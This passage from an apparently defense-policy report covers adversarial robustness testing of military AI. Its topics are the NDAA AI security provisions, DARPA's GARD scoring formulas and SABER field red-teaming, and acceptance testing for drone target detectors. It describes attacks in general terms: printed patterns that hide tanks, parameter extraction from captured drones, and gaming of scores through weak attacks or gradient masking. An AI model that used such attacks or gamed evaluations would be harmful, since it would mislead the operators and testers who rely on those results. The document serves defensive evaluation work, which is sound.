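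The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports earlier tests, while a system is still in development. According to CSIAC (2025), a defense information centre, the department's manuals state requirements and its guidebooks explain how to meet them. Guidebook advice on adaptive attacks would therefore bind a vendor only if the contract repeated it.

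#### The 2026 authorization act

Section 1512 calls for a security policy covering all the department's AI systems. The policy must address risks such as counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. According to a machine-generated summary, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department has 180 days to write the policy, until mid-June 2026, and a report is due by 31 August 2026.

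Section 1513 calls for a security framework for the AI that the department buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) says the department must weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* reports that the framework will become part of defense contract rules and of CMMC, a scheme that assesses contractors who handle certain kinds of regulated data.

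A contractor assessment can show that a vendor stores its training images securely, but a printed pattern could still fool the vendor's detector. The framework could also include a test of the product. If it doesn't, the buyer will have to require one in each contract.

#### GARD

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) described a research programme on defenses, planned to last four years. A contractor that developed defenses could not also build the testbed, and a government evaluator ran the tests. The attacks came only from published work, including papers that appeared during the programme, and contractors could not develop new ones. The testbed's builder could adapt an attack to a test scenario, for example by making it work in the physical world.

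The main score compared the accuracy a defense recovered with the accuracy the attack had taken away:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P},$$

where $N$ is the system's accuracy without attack or defense, $P$ its accuracy under attack without a defense, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new defense. The second score, DIBD, divided $M-P$ by $B-P$, where $B$ is accuracy under attack with an existing defense. Suppose $N$ is 90%, $P$ is 10%, $B$ is 40% and $M$ is 58%. DFOM is then 48/80, or 0.6, and DIBD is 48/30, or 1.6.

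| Phase | Goal for images (DFOM / DIBD) | Goal for sound and video (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | Above 0.7 / 2 | Above 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | Above 0.95 / 3 | Above 0.95 / 100 |

The example would meet the first goal for images but miss the second. No defense can recover more than 100 percentage points, so a DIBD above 100 was possible only if the existing defense recovered less than one point.

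DARPA warned that a tester could game a simpler measure, $N-M$, by using a weak attack and a weak defense. DFOM has a similar problem. If gradient masking makes the published attack fail, accuracy under attack stays at 90% and DFOM is 1, the score of a perfect defense. Some published attacks could already work around masking in 2019, so the result would have depended on which attacks the evaluator chose and how well they suited the defense.

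GARD's lasting products were mostly tools. DARPA (2021) described a public testbed called Armory that tests defenses against known attacks. It uses ART, the library whose version of Auto-PGD did much worse than the original in one AttackBench comparison. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, a DARPA official says that the programme built state-of-the-art defenses and gave some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The article reports no scores against the programme's goals, so a buyer cannot judge the claim from it. The Defense Department requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

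#### SABER

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) has the opposite emphasis. Its red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks complete systems in the field. SABER plans two exercises, each with four experiments over nine months. The team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in the first and to make drones fail their missions in the second. Contractors develop the attack tools and a government team uses them.

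Between experiments, the contractors can improve their attacks on the same system, much as an evaluator would under the army's requirement. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the programme is not interested in defense, although the red team will share feedback with the system's operators. The programme is meant to develop a testing method and does not decide whether the government accepts a product.

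Its score, called ARTE, combines damage and effort:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the attack's time and cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\theta$ depend on the exercise. With equal weights of one third, an attack with $P = 0.5$, $T = 0.4$ and $C = 0.3$ scores 2.5. Halving the time raises the score to 3.0, a 20% improvement that would meet the goal for month six even though the system performs no worse than before. The combined score suits a red team that wants to become faster and cheaper. For an acceptance test, the army needs separate figures for how often the detector fails and how hard it was to make it fail.

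Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the schedule runs from about those dates, the first exercise will continue into 2027. Until there are results, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) still fairly describes the starting point, which is that no well-developed capability exists to assess fielded AI systems for such weaknesses.

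### When the attacker is a state

A state can put many experts on one target for years, so no grade in the Common Criteria table sets an upper limit on what it can do. The army's requirement uses AVA_VAN.4 rather than AVA_VAN.5 because, under the fourth clause, AVA_VAN.5 would require evaluators to vouch for resistance to more than six months of expert effort, which they could only do by extrapolating. AVA_VAN.4 still involves some extrapolation, and the requirement relies on repeated tests to limit how long it depends on one result.

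A state also has reason to keep a successful attack secret until a battle. Outside researchers eventually exposed the flaws in Infineon's certified chips, but they cannot study a classified detector. An army that relied on failure reports might first learn of an attack when its drones missed a column of tanks. The yearly re-test is meant to find such attacks earlier.

The residual list should also be written for the drone unit using the detector. A commercial buyer can stop using a weak product, but the unit may have to fly with the detector it has. If a pattern covering 20% of a tank hides it, the unit should know that a tank may be present even when the detector finds none. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If it became law, units could use it to share such warnings.

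#### Captured drones

Drones crash and enemies shoot them down, so the requirement assumes that the enemy has a copy and gives no points for secrecy or access. This assumption may be too harsh. DARPA argues that laboratory studies often assume full access to a model and complete control over its inputs, which may misrepresent the danger in the field. In its SABER program, the red team starts without the model's parameters but may extract them from a fielded system as a first step. DARPA told contractors that the exercises will compare several levels of access, including full access. An army could reasonably award some points for access if the red team needed months to extract the parameters, but not if it needed only days.

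An earlier pass remains valid after a drone is lost, because the evaluator already assumed that would happen. The loss lets the enemy start developing an attack, and the three-month limit gives the evaluator a chance to find the same attack first.

#### The buyer as evaluator

Commercial certification exists partly because most buyers cannot test products themselves, but a defense ministry can, and American operational test agencies already do. The ministry can still use the Common Criteria roles if it assigns them to separate offices. The programme office that wants the system can act as sponsor, the test agency as evaluator, and a third office as evaluation authority. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could be the evaluation authority, since that office already approves exceptions to the manual for the programmes it oversees.

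A vendor may distrust a customer who is also the judge. Under the smartcard rules, a certification body settles disputes about scores, and the outside authority in the fifth clause would do the same. The vendor should be able to see the scripts and altered images that caused a failure and run them on its own copy.

#### Skills and clearances

DARPA requires everyone who takes part in SABER's exercises to hold a SECRET clearance, and the lead researcher on a proposal should be a US citizen. The red team works on site, which makes it hard to use people elsewhere, and contractors need approval before they publish. These rules exclude much of the academic field, whose members come from many countries and build careers on publications.

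In its SABER program, DARPA expects contractors to do much of their research in unclassified settings between exercises, and the government may supply a substitute system to practise on. An army could divide the work similarly by commissioning uncleared experts to attack a detector that is trained on public pictures and has the same defense as the real one. Cleared staff would then adapt those attacks to the real detector.

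The substitute would reveal the defense's design, though the requirement already assumes that the enemy knows it. A more serious problem is that a pattern that fools the substitute may not fool the real detector, which has different parameters. The cleared team still needs enough skill to rework the attack and to recognise when an attempt has failed because of the team's own mistake. A national laboratory could employ such a team permanently and lend it to each programme, which would also give its members experience with similar systems.

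### A grade as a target to build to

Critics can object that vendors will build to a fixed grade. A vendor who knows that patterns will cover at most 10% of a vehicle can train the detector on patterns of that size and ignore larger ones. An enemy who learned the figure would use a larger pattern. A vendor could also exploit the limit of six person-months by adding steps that waste an evaluator's time without making the detector more robust.

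Vendors can learn from a published grade how strong the attacks will be, but not which attacks the evaluator will use, as they could from a published list of tests. A vendor who makes every attack below 20 points fail has done what the army is paying for. The limit on pattern size is a weakness, because the claim has to state it before vendors can bid. The evaluator can reduce the problem by also testing patterns that cover 5% and 20% of the vehicle. These results would have no pass mark, but the army could announce in advance that it will consider them when choosing between detectors that pass, so a vendor whose detector performs much worse just above 10% would lose sales.

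Delay is harder to deal with. The single command, the source code and the late start to the clock remove the easiest ways to cause it, but a complicated defense could still withstand six months of attack and be broken in the seventh. The re-test helps because the evaluator starts with the notes and scripts from the first search and does not have to work through the same complications again.
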